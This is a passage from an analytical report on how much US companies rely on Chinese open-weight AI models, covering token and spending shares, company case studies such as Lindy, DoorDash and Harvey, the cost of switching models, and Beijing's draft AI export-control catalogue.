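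For large companies, the best recent evidence is less formal. Scott Likens, global chief AI engineer at the consulting firm PwC, told Kulp in August 2026 that open-weight models were probably among the top three subjects clients raised, because their token bills had shot up. Some clients were experimenting with the models in specific areas, but he said of actual use, "I don't see it at scale at this point." Likens has an inside view of many large companies, but this is one person's impression, and it covers open-weight models from any country. It is consistent with Kharazian's description, in the same article, of spending growth as "marginal but meaningful".

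Some press reports give a much higher figure. eWeek, for example, says that 80% of developers worldwide who use open-source tools are building with Chinese models, and attributes this to research by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an investor in OpenRouter. The figure comes from a remark that Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, made to The Economist in August 2025. He estimated that if a start-up pitching to Andreessen Horowitz used an open model, there was an 80% chance that the model was Chinese. His estimate was not based on a survey of developers.

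Casado later explained on X that only about 20% to 30% of the start-ups used open models. If 80% of those used a Chinese model, the share among all the start-ups was 16% to 24%, which is still striking for 2025 but far below 80%. Later retellings applied the 80% figure to developers worldwide instead of start-ups visiting one firm, and described the estimate as research. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI as well as OpenRouter.

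### Why the shares of tokens and spending differ

Chinese models account for around 60% of US companies' tokens on OpenRouter, yet few businesses on Ramp seem to pay for them. This is partly because Ramp's figure is a share of the businesses on Ramp, while OpenRouter's is a share of the text that its own customers process. A small group of heavy users, most of them also paying Anthropic, could produce both results.

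Price explains the rest. Suppose a company buys 100 million output tokens in a month, 60 million from a Chinese model at $0.87 per million and 40 million from an American one at $50 per million. It pays $52.20 for the Chinese model and $2,000 for the American one, so the Chinese model produces 60% of the tokens but accounts for about 2.5% of the spending.

When a company uses two models, the cheaper one's share of spending is t / (t + (1 − t) × r), where t is its share of tokens and r is the other model's price per token divided by its own. In the example, r is about 57. It is usually smaller in practice because companies also use mid-priced American models and most of the tokens they pay for are input tokens, which cost less than output tokens.

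Vercel's gateway provides a real case. Its monthly reports give both shares for the same customers:

| Month (2026) | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Just under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

In *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) calculated from the August figures that closed models cost about 7.8 times as much per token as open-weight models. The open-weight share of tokens had passed 70% by 19 October, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026). If the price ratio on OpenRouter were also 7.8, a 60% share of tokens there would amount to about 16% of spending.

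Vercel estimates spending by multiplying each customer's tokens by the model developer's list price, without accounting for discounts. If big customers negotiate lower prices from Anthropic or OpenAI, open-weight models' true share of spending is a little higher.

In *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), Vercel counts only four laboratories in the "open-weight" shares of tokens and spending: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, which serve their own models on its gateway. All four are Chinese, so the label "open-weight" could mislead by sounding broader. Vercel calls the method conservative because it leaves out open-weight models that other companies host.

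Taken literally, this means more than a third of the gateway's tokens in July went to Chinese developers' own services, where Beijing could order access cut off. OpenRouter's published shares don't show this. Vercel's customers aren't all American, so the figure can't be applied directly to US companies, but it is evidence against the idea that most use of Chinese models already runs on American servers. Vercel also counted customers by model, regardless of who hosted it, and found that roughly one in eight of its enterprise customers was running an open-weight model in production in June. That count included American models such as Google's Gemma.

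DeepSeek's revenue is consistent with heavy use that brings in little money. The heaviest AI spenders on Ramp spent a median of $10,200 per employee in October. At that rate, a company with about a thousand employees would spend as much on AI in a month as DeepSeek took in worldwide in an average month.

### Which share matters for exposure

Whether spending or token counts better measure dependence rests partly on which models a limit would cover. Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had 17% of Vercel's tokens in May but only about 1% of spending. When the Chinese laboratories' share of spending more than doubled in July, over 90% of the growth came from Moonshot and Z.ai. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that their new models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2,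 cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. If a limit covered only flagship models, spending would therefore probably be the better guide, because it gives them more weight than token counts do.

For a broader cut-off, the share of tokens is a better starting point because it indicates how much work would have to move, though it exaggerates that amount when agents send the same text repeatedly. The share of spending is more misleading because it reflects current prices, so the cheaper the Chinese model is, the less its loss appears to matter. In the example above, the Chinese model accounts for 60% of tokens but only 2.5% of a $2,052 bill. If the company moved all of that work to the $50 model, its bill would rise to $5,000. If an American model at $3 per million tokens could do the work, the bill would rise only 6%, to $2,180. The size of the increase depends on which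 replacement the company can use, which neither share measures.

The two shares also don't measure how hard it is to switch models. On Vercel's gateway, changing models takes one line of code. Of the thousands of teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models between the two months. A company that has post-trained Qwen on its own data and runs it on its own servers would have far more to redo, and neither Vercel nor Ramp would count it as a user of Chinese AI.

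## What individual companies have done

Companies' own accounts suggest that a Chinese model would take some of them more work to replace than others. Coinbase, DoorDash and SmartBear use or are testing Chinese models for requests that another model could handle with few changes. Lindy has tuned its product around a DeepSeek model, and Airbnb has probably done something similar with Qwen. Cursor and Harvey depend most heavily on Chinese weights because each has trained its own model on top of Kimi.

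| Company | Chinese model | Task | Access route | Other models in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase | GLM 5.2, Kimi 2.7 | Engineers' default model | Through the company's own gateway | Any that engineers choose |
| DoorDash | Kimi K2.6 | First stage of code review | Unclear | Claude |
| SmartBear | DeepSeek v4 and GLM-5 of interest | Routing work between software tools | Still testing | Unclear |
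| Lindy | DeepSeek v4 Flash | Email, calendars, meetings | American host | Claude Sonnet |
| Airbnb | Qwen | Customer service | American host or own machines | Unclear |
| Cursor | Kimi K2.5 | Base of its Composer coding models | American host | Grok 4.5 and others |
| Harvey | Kimi K3 | Base of its Tenet legal model | American host | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |

### Requests that another model could take over

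Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, is trying out Chinese models as the default for its engineers. Chief executive Brian Armstrong wrote on X in late June 2026 that the company was "experimenting with defaulting to open weight models" such as GLM 5.2 and Kimi 2.7, according to Econdash's *Coinbase's CEO outlined 5 strategies to keep AI spend low*. The Decoder's *Coinbase joins the rush to Chinese AI models* says the company "now runs on" them, a stronger claim than Armstrong's. Engineers can still choose any model. Their requests go through Coinbase's own gateway, so the company could change the default back in one place.

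Coinbase cut its AI spending "nearly in half" while using more tokens, according to a passage from The Information reprinted in West Coast Stat Views' *Precarious Times* (2026). Using Chinese models was only one of several measures it took. Slashpage's *AI News Digest* (2026) also lists automatic routing by task and price, and a rise in cache hits (repeated input, which costs less) from 5% to 60%. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, that rise alone would cut input costs by about 52%. The drop in spending is therefore poor evidence of how much Chinese models save Coinbase or how much losing them would cost it.

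If China cut off access to Z.ai's and Moonshot's models, Coinbase could keep using the current versions as long as an American host serves them, but it would not get later ones. It would lose the current versions too if its requests go directly to the two Chinese companies.

DoorDash, the food delivery company, uses Kimi K2.6 in an internal tool that checks proposed code changes for mistakes. One model, the "scout", reads the change and flags suspicious places, and a stronger "reviewer" model then investigates them. Co-founder Andy Fang said in July that using the Moonshot model brought "better quality" at a "cheaper cost", as Sataua (2026), in *Businesses are experimenting with cheaper Chinese AI models*, reported. The results that DoorDash published for 105 test cases, mostly drawn from past changes, are more mixed:

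| Scout | Reviewer | Real problems found | Weighted recall | Cost per code change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 504 | 53.6% | $3.91 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Claude Fable 5 | 537 | 65.2% | $3.81 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 396 | 45.8% | $2.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 226 | 32.9% | $5.06 |

Weighted recall is the share of known problems that the tool found, with serious problems counting for more. Kimi with Fable did better than the all-Claude version and cost only ten cents less, but that comparison changes both models at once. With Opus 4.8 as the reviewer in both cases, using Kimi as the scout cut the cost by 40%, but the tool found about a fifth fewer problems. Anthropic's Fable therefore probably accounts for much of the better quality in the first comparison. DoorDash published no result for Fable with an American scout, so outsiders can't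 tell what DoorDash would lose without Kimi.

DoorDash designed the tool so that either model can be replaced separately, but it would need to test any replacement first. Sonnet 5 is newer than Sonnet 4.6, but as a scout it cost more and led to fewer than half as many real problems being found. A company that switched to the newest American model on the day of a cut-off, without testing it, might not notice for weeks how much its reviewer was missing. DoorDash also relies heavily on Claude elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Q&A* with Fang, it uses the Claude Code programming tool across the entire company.

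SmartBear, which makes software for IT departments, was still testing open-weight models in August. Its vice-president of AI and architecture, Fitz Nowlan, told Kulp that the company would start sending some prompts to them if the benefits justified the costs. Nowlan was considering them for technical jobs such as tool calling, where a model chooses which program to run next, and thought political bias in a Chinese model would matter little for such work. Another reason to use open-weight models was that the developer of a closed model might one day launch a product that competes with SmartBear's. Since SmartBear had not yet committed to using open-weight models in its product, a cut-off at that stage would have removed an option and wasted some engineers' time.

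To switch models, companies at this level have to choose a replacement, change a setting, run their existing tests, and compare the costs and mistakes. This probably takes days if they already have a benchmark like DoorDash's. Companies without one would have to build it or risk switching without it.

### Workflows tuned to one model

The start-up Lindy makes an assistant that writes emails, manages calendars and prepares meetings. Chief executive Flo Crivello told US public radio network NPR that Anthropic had been Lindy's largest expense, ahead of the payroll for more than two dozen employees. Lindy engineer Škvorc explains in *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek* that the company moved most of its traffic from Claude and Gemini to DeepSeek v4 Flash, but still uses Claude Sonnet when a user selects it or a task needs a more intelligent model. Crivello had slightly exaggerated the move in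 June, announcing that 100% of traffic had gone to DeepSeek. The cost of running the models fell by about 90% on the routes that moved.

Škvorc's account is also the most useful public description of what switching involves. Lindy would have to repeat most of these steps to leave DeepSeek:

1. Replay real past tasks through several candidate models and score the answers.
2. Test each candidate on more than one host. Lindy found that the same model scored differently depending on who served it, perhaps because some hosts ran compressed versions.
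3. Rewrite the prompts until the scores roughly match those of the old model. Lindy partly automated this with GEPA, a method that improves prompts by testing them.
4. Give the new model to employees and a small share of customers.
5. Increase that share gradually while checking live results and whether customers keep using the product, which takes at least a few weeks.

The last two steps are there because test scores can mislead. Kimi K2.5 passed Lindy's tests, but Lindy dropped it after giving it to a few real users, one of whom complained that the assistant seemed to have had brain surgery overnight.

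In an emergency Lindy could send its traffic back to Sonnet much faster, since that connection still works and the company presumably still has its old prompts. Finding another model that is both cheap and good enough for its users would take longer. Beijing is unlikely to cause such an emergency, though, because Lindy uses DeepSeek through Atlas Cloud, which The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek* describes as a US company running the model on US soil. A Chinese order could deprive Lindy of later DeepSeek versions but not of the one it uses. Losing those later versions would still hurt, since Lindy's pricing, according to Škvorc, works only if running models keeps getting cheaper.

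Another company reports a smaller saving from the same kind of move. According to *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek without breaking everything*, annual spending on the first three types of agent it switched to DeepSeek fell by 62%, from roughly $606,000 to $231,000. The company had mostly been using Claude through Amazon's cloud.

Airbnb has published much less. It uses Qwen in its customer service chatbot, and chief executive Brian Chesky said in May that the company preferred the model in certain situations, according to a Forbes report cited in the state-run Global Times (Chen, 2026, *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses*). The average time to resolve a customer's problem fell from nearly three hours to six seconds after Airbnb introduced the chatbot. This compares service before and after the chatbot, so it can't show whether Qwen did better than an American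 model would have.

Chesky has said that Chinese companies have no access to Airbnb's data, which implies that Airbnb runs Qwen on its own machines or through an American host. If so, it could keep using its current version after a cut-off. To replace Qwen, Airbnb would have to take much the same steps as Lindy, probably with more care, because a customer service bot that misstates a refund rule can immediately cost the company money.

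### Products trained on Chinese weights

Cursor built Composer 2, released in March 2026, from Kimi K2.5. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), its research team first continued Kimi's pretraining on data that emphasized code. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of text. The team then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that these tasks closely imitated real use of Cursor. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor then used the same method for Composer 2.5.

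Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi K2.5 weights. According to Cursor's *Composer* page, Cursor's own additional training made up 85% of the computing that went into the model, which leaves 15% for Moonshot's work. On these figures, making a similar base would have added only about 18% to Cursor's own computing, though Cursor would also have needed data and people experienced in training such a model from scratch. Repeating Cursor's additional training on a different base would take far more computing than making the base.

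Cursor used Kimi K2.5 on Fireworks AI's servers under what Moonshot called an authorised commercial partnership (quoted in Willison, 2026). A cut-off might end the partnership, but Fireworks would still have the weights, so Cursor's customers could keep using Composer 2.5. Some customers may already use Kimi in more than one way. For example, an engineering manager at Coinbase praises Composer 2.5 on Cursor's page.

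Cursor is already building models without Moonshot. In July it released Grok 4.5, trained jointly with SpaceXAI on data that included trillions of tokens from Cursor's own product, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*. SpaceX has since bought the company, and on 30 November it renamed the product Grok Build, according to Faisal's *Cursor Is Now Grok Build* (2026). Cursor and SpaceXAI are also training a much larger model from scratch. However, Cursor still offers Composer 2.5 and has promised new models of that size without saying which base model they will use. Grok 4.5 isn't an equivalent replacement for Composer 2.5, because it costs four times as much per input token as the standard version.

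Harvey, which makes AI software for law firms, introduced Tenet on 20 August. The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here* describes Tenet as using Chinese weights for privileged client work. But Harvey calls it a research preview and says it is still working to bring the research into production, so for now losing Kimi, the Chinese model underlying Tenet, would set back the project without interrupting a service.

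Harvey and Fireworks trained Kimi K3 on about 1,750 simulated legal tasks, using roughly 150 of Nvidia's B300 chips over two months, or around 216,000 chip-hours if the chips ran throughout. Each task had a set of documents, instructions like those a law firm partner might give, and an average of 50 criteria for grading the result. Kimi 2.6 graded the results. Harvey also trained related models on GLM-5.2 and a small Qwen model, so its research uses models from three Chinese developers.

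According to Fireworks, Tenet met every criterion in 19.7% of tasks on Harvey's benchmark, compared with 10.8% for the original Kimi K3, and cost about the same to run ($5.92 a task against $5.62). On a separate test of corporate legal work, Fireworks reports that the score rose from 58.8% with the original K3 to 74.0% with Tenet. But the original K3 already scored 67.5% when Harvey ran it in its own harness, the software that gives a model its files and tools. More than half of the improvement therefore came from the harness rather than training. Harvey could keep the harness if it changed models, but the benefit would depend on the model, since the harness helped Claude Fable 5 and made GPT-5.6 Sol slightly worse.

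To leave Kimi, either company would first need another base model of suitable size, with a licence that allows commercial use. It would then have to repeat the training, because the changes made to one model's weights don't fit another model's network. Engineers would again have to make the training system and the servers that run the finished model calculate in almost exactly the same way, because reinforcement learning can fail partway through if they differ. The company would then test the new model and release it gradually, as Lindy did. It could reuse its training tasks, grading criteria and customer data, which are often the hardest part to produce. Harvey, for instance, paid particular attention to data from human legal experts.

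Most of this work would be necessary for a new Chinese model too. If Cursor wanted to move Composer from Kimi K2.5 to K3, it would have to train again on the new weights. The extra cost of a cut-off is therefore the difference between retraining on the next Kimi and retraining on another model, and Cursor would face it only when it wanted a better base model. Harvey saw similar improvements in the detail and citations of answers with Nvidia's Nemotron, an American open-weight model, which suggests that the method isn't tied to Kimi.

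### Fallbacks and returns

None of these companies appears to have announced that it is moving work back from Chinese models to American ones, although Cursor's joint work with SpaceXAI may have that effect. Crivello has said that Lindy would switch back if Anthropic cut its prices. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian told NPR that American developers would probably respond competitively, the only reason he gave for doubting the future of Chinese models in the US. Companies may well return because of price before any order from Beijing forces them to.

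Companies have rarely named a fallback explicitly, but most of them already use a model that could serve as one. Lindy has Sonnet, Coinbase's engineers can choose any model, and Harvey has for years sent customers' work to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Having other models available is not the same as having a plan to replace Chinese ones. On 31 July, the House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) asked DoorDash for any plan it had to suspend or replace Kimi if access became restricted. The request covers American restrictions as well as Chinese ones.

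Many of the alternatives that companies have tested are also Chinese. Coinbase named GLM alongside Kimi, and Lindy compared DeepSeek with GLM and Kimi. Having these alternatives protects companies if one developer raises its prices or stops releasing weights, but not if an order covers all Chinese developers. Kulp reports that Tanium, a cybersecurity company, is looking at an American model, Inkling from Thinking Machines Lab, partly because Tanium's technology chief isn't sure that customers should be given Chinese ones. Yet a Hugging Face report that Chen cites lists Inkling among the large American models that build on Chinese models or use material from Chinese laboratories.

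### How far to trust the public cases

Companies that publicly describe a switch have usually made it work, and several are also advertising. Škvorc's article ends by inviting readers to apply for a job at Lindy, and Fireworks sells the training service that Harvey used. No auditor has checked the savings. Lindy's 90% saving covers only running costs on the routes that moved, and excludes the time engineers spent testing and rewriting prompts.

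Quality scores depend heavily on the test set-up. Kimi's website reports that the research firm Artificial Analysis measured the original K3 at 26.7% on Harvey's benchmark, using different software around the model. That is higher than the 19.7% Tenet scored in Harvey's own comparison. Tenet's improvement over K3 is still valid within Harvey's set-up, but scores from the two set-ups are not comparable.

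Companies mostly keep failed trials private, and Lindy's account of Kimi K2.5 is a rare exception. Companies that never switched also get less attention. Jon Gordner, who runs the start-up Comment.io, told NPR that a cheaper model wasn't worth it if his team had to spend two or three more weeks fixing its mistakes.

Companies have a political reason not to disclose that they use Chinese models. When Cursor launched Composer 2, Moonshot did not confirm that it was based on Kimi until reports of this had appeared. Uber's chief executive has complained publicly about AI costs, but the company didn't answer when reporters asked whether it used Chinese models. The two House committees wrote to Airbnb and Cursor's maker, Anysphere, in April. They later wrote to DoorDash, 25 days after Fang's post about Kimi, and asked for a full inventory of Chinese models, monthly token volumes and internal messages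 about the decision. A large company has much more to lose from such a letter than a start-up like Lindy, so large companies are probably underrepresented among the public cases.

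## What Beijing has discussed, drafted and put into force

Only one of the limits discussed since July is in force. Since 16 October 2026, Chinese companies have had to register certain AI exports with the Ministry of Commerce in advance. The licence rules that could stop an export were still a draft when the comment period ended on 15 November. The only evidence for other ideas, such as restricting who may fund Chinese AI start-ups, is what an anonymous source told Reuters.

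### What anonymous sources described in July

The Reuters report of 7 July, as carried by The Straits Times, relied on three people familiar with meetings that officials had held with technology companies over the previous month. The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, and the state planning agency sent officials. The companies included Alibaba, Z.ai and ByteDance, which created TikTok. Two of the sources said the meetings covered limits on the most advanced models, both open and closed. Two said the limits might apply only to future models.

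One source also described ideas for making it an offence under the national security law to leak or steal proprietary AI technology, and for restricting who may fund AI start-ups. Reuters couldn't establish whether or when any limits would start. Neither the ministry nor the companies answered its questions.

On 21 July, the Financial Times reported that regulators were consulting AI and chip companies about tighter export controls. It named the same three AI companies, according to *China is still mulling model controls* (2026), a note from Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy. The Financial Times said the limits would affect downloads of model weights, but foreigners would keep their online access. The two news organisations may have spoken to the same people, so the second report may not be independent confirmation of the first.

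Reuters also pointed to a possible design for the limits. In May, the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on open-source AI, and a court journal published a summary that included a three-tier system. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, trace the system to one participant, Chen Bing of Nankai University. Chen proposed that:

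1. developers of basic, general-purpose open-source technology would only have to file a notice with regulators;
2. strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment;
3. developers would in principle not open-source core technology that bears on national security, or would do so only within strict limits.

A scholar's proposal at a court event has no legal force. But Cheung and Wang report that Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining similar ideas to a general audience by late July.

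### The registration duty

The first official text followed on 16 October, when China's Ministry of Commerce issued Announcement No. 48 jointly with the Ministry of Science and Technology (商务部, 2026). The announcement invites comments on additions to China's catalogue of controlled technologies and requires exporters of the proposed additions to register in the meantime.

A Chinese company must register before it does any of the following with a listed technology:

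- transfers ownership to someone abroad, for example by selling the intellectual property;
- licenses the technology for use abroad;
- comes under foreign ownership or control, if it owns the technology;
- exports it in some other way that the ministry has specified.

The last item lets the ministry widen the duty by issuing a notice. The duty also covers exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October. The exporter has to name the recipient and the country, describe the technology and its intended use, and estimate the value of the deal.

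Registration differs from a licence because the announcement sets no test that an export must pass. Its stated purposes include learning how much demand there is for such exports. Registration also gives officials advance notice of a deal, and they could use that time to discourage a company informally. The ministry's spokesperson said in a question-and-answer text carried by CCTV News that companies must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. A cautious company will probably register even when it doubts that it has to.

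An American company that uses a Chinese model does not have to register anything, because the exporter must do that. The company might notice only a delay before a new model appears.

### The draft catalogue

China has kept a catalogue of controlled technologies since 2001. The 2025 version, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists prohibited technologies, which companies may never export, and restricted ones, which they may export only with permission. Other laws govern how officials decide whether to grant it. Under China's regulations on technology trade, officials have up to 30 working days to rule on an application, and the exporter may not negotiate the substance of a deal until they approve the application.

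The draft would add 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. It would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of the other 26. Xinhua, the state news agency, reports that one of the prohibited AI entries covers the use of AI to generate and mutate malicious code. The spokesperson said that most AI technology would remain free to export.

The announcement gives no date for the final catalogue. The previous revision, which added battery technology, took about six months from the draft in January 2025 to the final text in July, and the one before it took almost a year. At the faster pace, the AI entries would take effect around April 2027, and the registration duty would last until then.

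Work on the draft began in the first half of 2026, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary published on 22 October. Two lawyers who took part in the discussions told Yuyuan Tantian that officials had kept adjusting the AI entries as the industry developed, and that the published version included many of the companies' suggestions. This fits the Reuters report of meetings in June and early July. The anonymous sources were right on the main points: the commerce ministry was in charge, open models were included, and models already released were unaffected. The announcement doesn't include the other two ideas, on national security offences and start-up funding.

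### Which models the draft would restrict

The technology behind a large model falls into the restricted category if it meets any one of three conditions, according to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a magazine article on the draft's technical annex:

- training the model took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability ranks among the top ten in the world.

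Yuyuan Tantian gives the same three figures. A separate test concerns training data and applies to models of any size. China's data security law defines two classes of sensitive data, "important" and the more sensitive "core", by the harm that their misuse could do to the country. A model offered as a service would be restricted if its developer had trained it on China's important data, and prohibited if the developer had used core data. This test probably would not affect most models trained mainly on public text and code.

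Kimi K3 has a reported 2.8 trillion parameters, well over the size threshold, and very likely meets the ranking condition too. *China* (2026), a briefing by the risk consultancy AKE Group, says that independent evaluators placed Kimi K3 third among all model families on several composite benchmarks. 荣 lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as above 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 1.6 trillion, is below the size threshold, but 荣 writes that it ranks in the top ten and would therefore be restricted if its weights weren't already public.

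Few current Chinese models are likely to meet the first condition. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token of training text. V4-Pro uses about 3% of its parameters at a time, or roughly 48 billion. To reach 10²⁶ operations, DeepSeek would have had to train it on about 350 trillion tokens:

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 48 billion) ≈ 350 trillion

Developers of large models have typically reported training on tens of trillions of tokens. The rule leaves out reinforcement learning, which can add a lot of computation, but V4-Pro is probably still far below the threshold. Because Chinese developers use computation sparingly, the other two conditions matter more.

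A smaller model might meet none of the three criteria. Cursor built Composer from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has about 1 trillion parameters. Moonshot could export a new model of that size without a licence, unless it ranked in the top ten or Moonshot had trained it on sensitive data. The cheap "Flash" models that handle most of the Chinese traffic on OpenRouter are even less likely to need a licence.

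The ranking condition is the hardest to apply. Neither Rong nor Yuyuan Tantian says which ranking counts, and public rankings often disagree. A model could also enter the top ten at launch and drop out two months later. The spokesperson said the ministries would remove outdated technology from the catalogue, but they have revised it only every few years, much too slowly to keep up with AI models.

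The draft also has separate entries for agents. 荣 reports that technology for calling software tools would be restricted if it supported at least 200 third-party tools, chose the right one at least 90% of the time, and succeeded at least 90% of the time when using three or more together. Another threshold concerns systems that run 60 or more agents at once. 荣 expects these entries to affect the agent products of Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai if the companies transfer the technology abroad or install it there. Chinese agent software used by an American company could therefore need a licence even if the model it runs on doesn't.

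### What the exceptions leave open

The draft has three exceptions that matter to American companies:

- **Technology that is already public.** The catalogue would not cover technology that has become public through open-sourcing, academic papers or similar means.
- **Open-source releases.** A developer that open-sources restricted AI technology would need a licence but would get it automatically. The spokesperson said that exporters could "basically" go ahead as soon as they had applied.
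- **Online services.** The rules would not cover foreigners' use of a restricted model through an API, a website, an app or a subscription service, or small versions that run on the user's own device.

The first exception would cover American companies' use of Kimi K3, despite the model's size, because its weights are public. The exception probably doesn't extend to what Moonshot has not released, such as its training code and data, so Moonshot would likely need an ordinary licence to sell those to an American company. Baidu would likely need one too to put ERNIE 5.0 on an American company's servers, because it has not released that model's weights.

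For a future model, the result depends on its size, its ranking and the access route:

| Access route | Future model that meets a threshold | Future model that meets none |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | Outside the rules | Outside the rules |
| An American host or the company's own machines, with published weights | Automatic licence for the developer's release | No licence |
| An American host or the company's own machines, with unpublished weights | Probably an ordinary licence | No licence |
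| A product built on published weights | Automatic licence for the release of the base model | No licence |

The licence in the last row covers only the Chinese developer's release of the weights. If Cursor or Harvey then trained them further in the United States, that training would not be a Chinese export.

The third row covers private deals. The spokesperson said that installing restricted technology abroad is an export, but that a company can get an automatic licence if it uses its own overseas cloud, where the risk is "relatively controllable". Alibaba could probably get an automatic licence to run a closed Qwen model in one of its own foreign data centres, but a developer probably could not get one to hand a closed model to Microsoft or Amazon. Such deals could become more common if Chinese developers publish fewer weights and try to earn more from American cloud companies, as Moonshot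 has been doing with K3.

The ministry's draft would keep online access open, as the Financial Times reported in July, but it differs from that report by proposing to let developers keep publishing weights. It is also much milder than Chen's three tiers, because a frontier open model would get an automatic licence, whereas Chen wanted a security assessment.

The exception for online services applies only to export licences and doesn't guarantee that the services will continue. The draft doesn't include the power to restrict foreign users' access that the Wall Street Journal described, but Beijing could create that power under another law.

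### Will large open releases end?

Industry observers disagree about how much will change. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, a newsletter article published before the draft, advises readers not to assume that Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek will keep publishing every new model's weights worldwide. Chinese open models are unlikely to disappear, according to the article, but it recommends keeping a backup supplier and avoiding products that work with only one model family.

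The draft gave people a specific reason for this worry. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), from one of China's leading business news organisations, opens with the restriction on models above 2 trillion parameters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the proposals as Beijing's latest move to keep strategically important technology from leaving the country. Within days, according to Yuyuan Tantian, people in the markets and foreign policy circles were asking whether China was about to stop AI exports.

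Yuyuan Tantian answered that Chinese companies could keep selling AI abroad. It had an obvious interest in calming foreign customers, and its article partly defends the policy, but its main evidence is in the published text. The spokesperson put more effort into explaining what the rules would exclude than what they would cover, and Caixin, in its summary, mentions the automatic licences for future open releases directly after the size restriction.

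DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first test cases. Yuyuan Tantian reported late on 22 October that both had registered, then released models openly and licensed them for use abroad, so registration had taken six days at most. MiniMax confirmed its part of the report the next day in a filing to the Hong Kong stock exchange, reported in 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). The filing is better evidence than a state media post because a listed company can get into serious trouble for misleading investors. The state media post is the only source for DeepSeek.

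MiniMax's registration covers some models it had recently released and some it expected to release. A developer can evidently register an open release in advance without knowing who will download the weights. MiniMax didn't name the models or say which threshold they met. It may have registered as a precaution, or because its models fall under the entries for agents.

DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration that has no published grounds for refusal. The licence rules were only a draft, so nobody had yet cleared them. The headline of Stan (2026), *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, therefore slightly overstates what the companies had done. As ChinaTechNews points out, people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models, so its registration didn't open a new market.

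Some people in the Chinese industry think the rules could even help exports. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) quotes an analyst at a large brokerage as saying that foreign customers had been holding back because they were unsure about compliance. The founder of a start-up that sells to foreign businesses told the same reporters that smaller companies used to have to guess where the legal limits were, and were often overcautious. Neither speaker is named, and both work in businesses that benefit from optimism about Chinese AI. Their point is plausible for small developers, but the traffic records show little sign that foreign customers were holding back in 2026.

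Moonshot's behaviour is stronger evidence that open releases will continue for now. It published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule, less than three weeks after the Reuters report and six days after the one in the Financial Times. Officials were by then deep in discussions about limiting models of this kind, but they did not stop the release. Ten days before the release, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works for OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed companies to release such a capable model with open weights. Moonshot has since also released the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

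On this evidence, the prediction that large open releases will end has been wrong so far. But the registrations and releases don't show how officials will use the licence rules once they are in force, or what they would do with a model they considered dangerous. The ministry could withdraw the automatic licence for a particular kind of model simply by revising the catalogue again.

Developers can have commercial reasons to keep a model closed, so that decision alone would not show that Beijing had intervened. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026 between a technical team that wanted to publish all the weights and managers who cared more about API revenue. Better signs of intervention would be a refused licence, a long gap between a model's registration and its release, or a model whose weights were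 available only inside China.

### How a licence rule held up the sale of TikTok

The catalogue has already affected one large American deal. In August 2020, President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business, and Microsoft and Oracle were among the interested companies. On 28 August, during the talks, the two Chinese ministries published a revised catalogue. It was only the second revision since 2001, according to *China Updates its Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted from Export* (Battaglia, Xiao and colleagues, 2020).

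The new restricted entries included technology that analyses data to recommend content to individual users. That described TikTok's algorithm, probably the most valuable part of the business. The catalogue didn't mention TikTok, but a day later Xinhua quoted a Chinese trade scholar saying ByteDance should consider whether to suspend the talks. ByteDance promised to comply with the rules. From then on, the company could not sell the algorithm to an American buyer without Beijing's permission.

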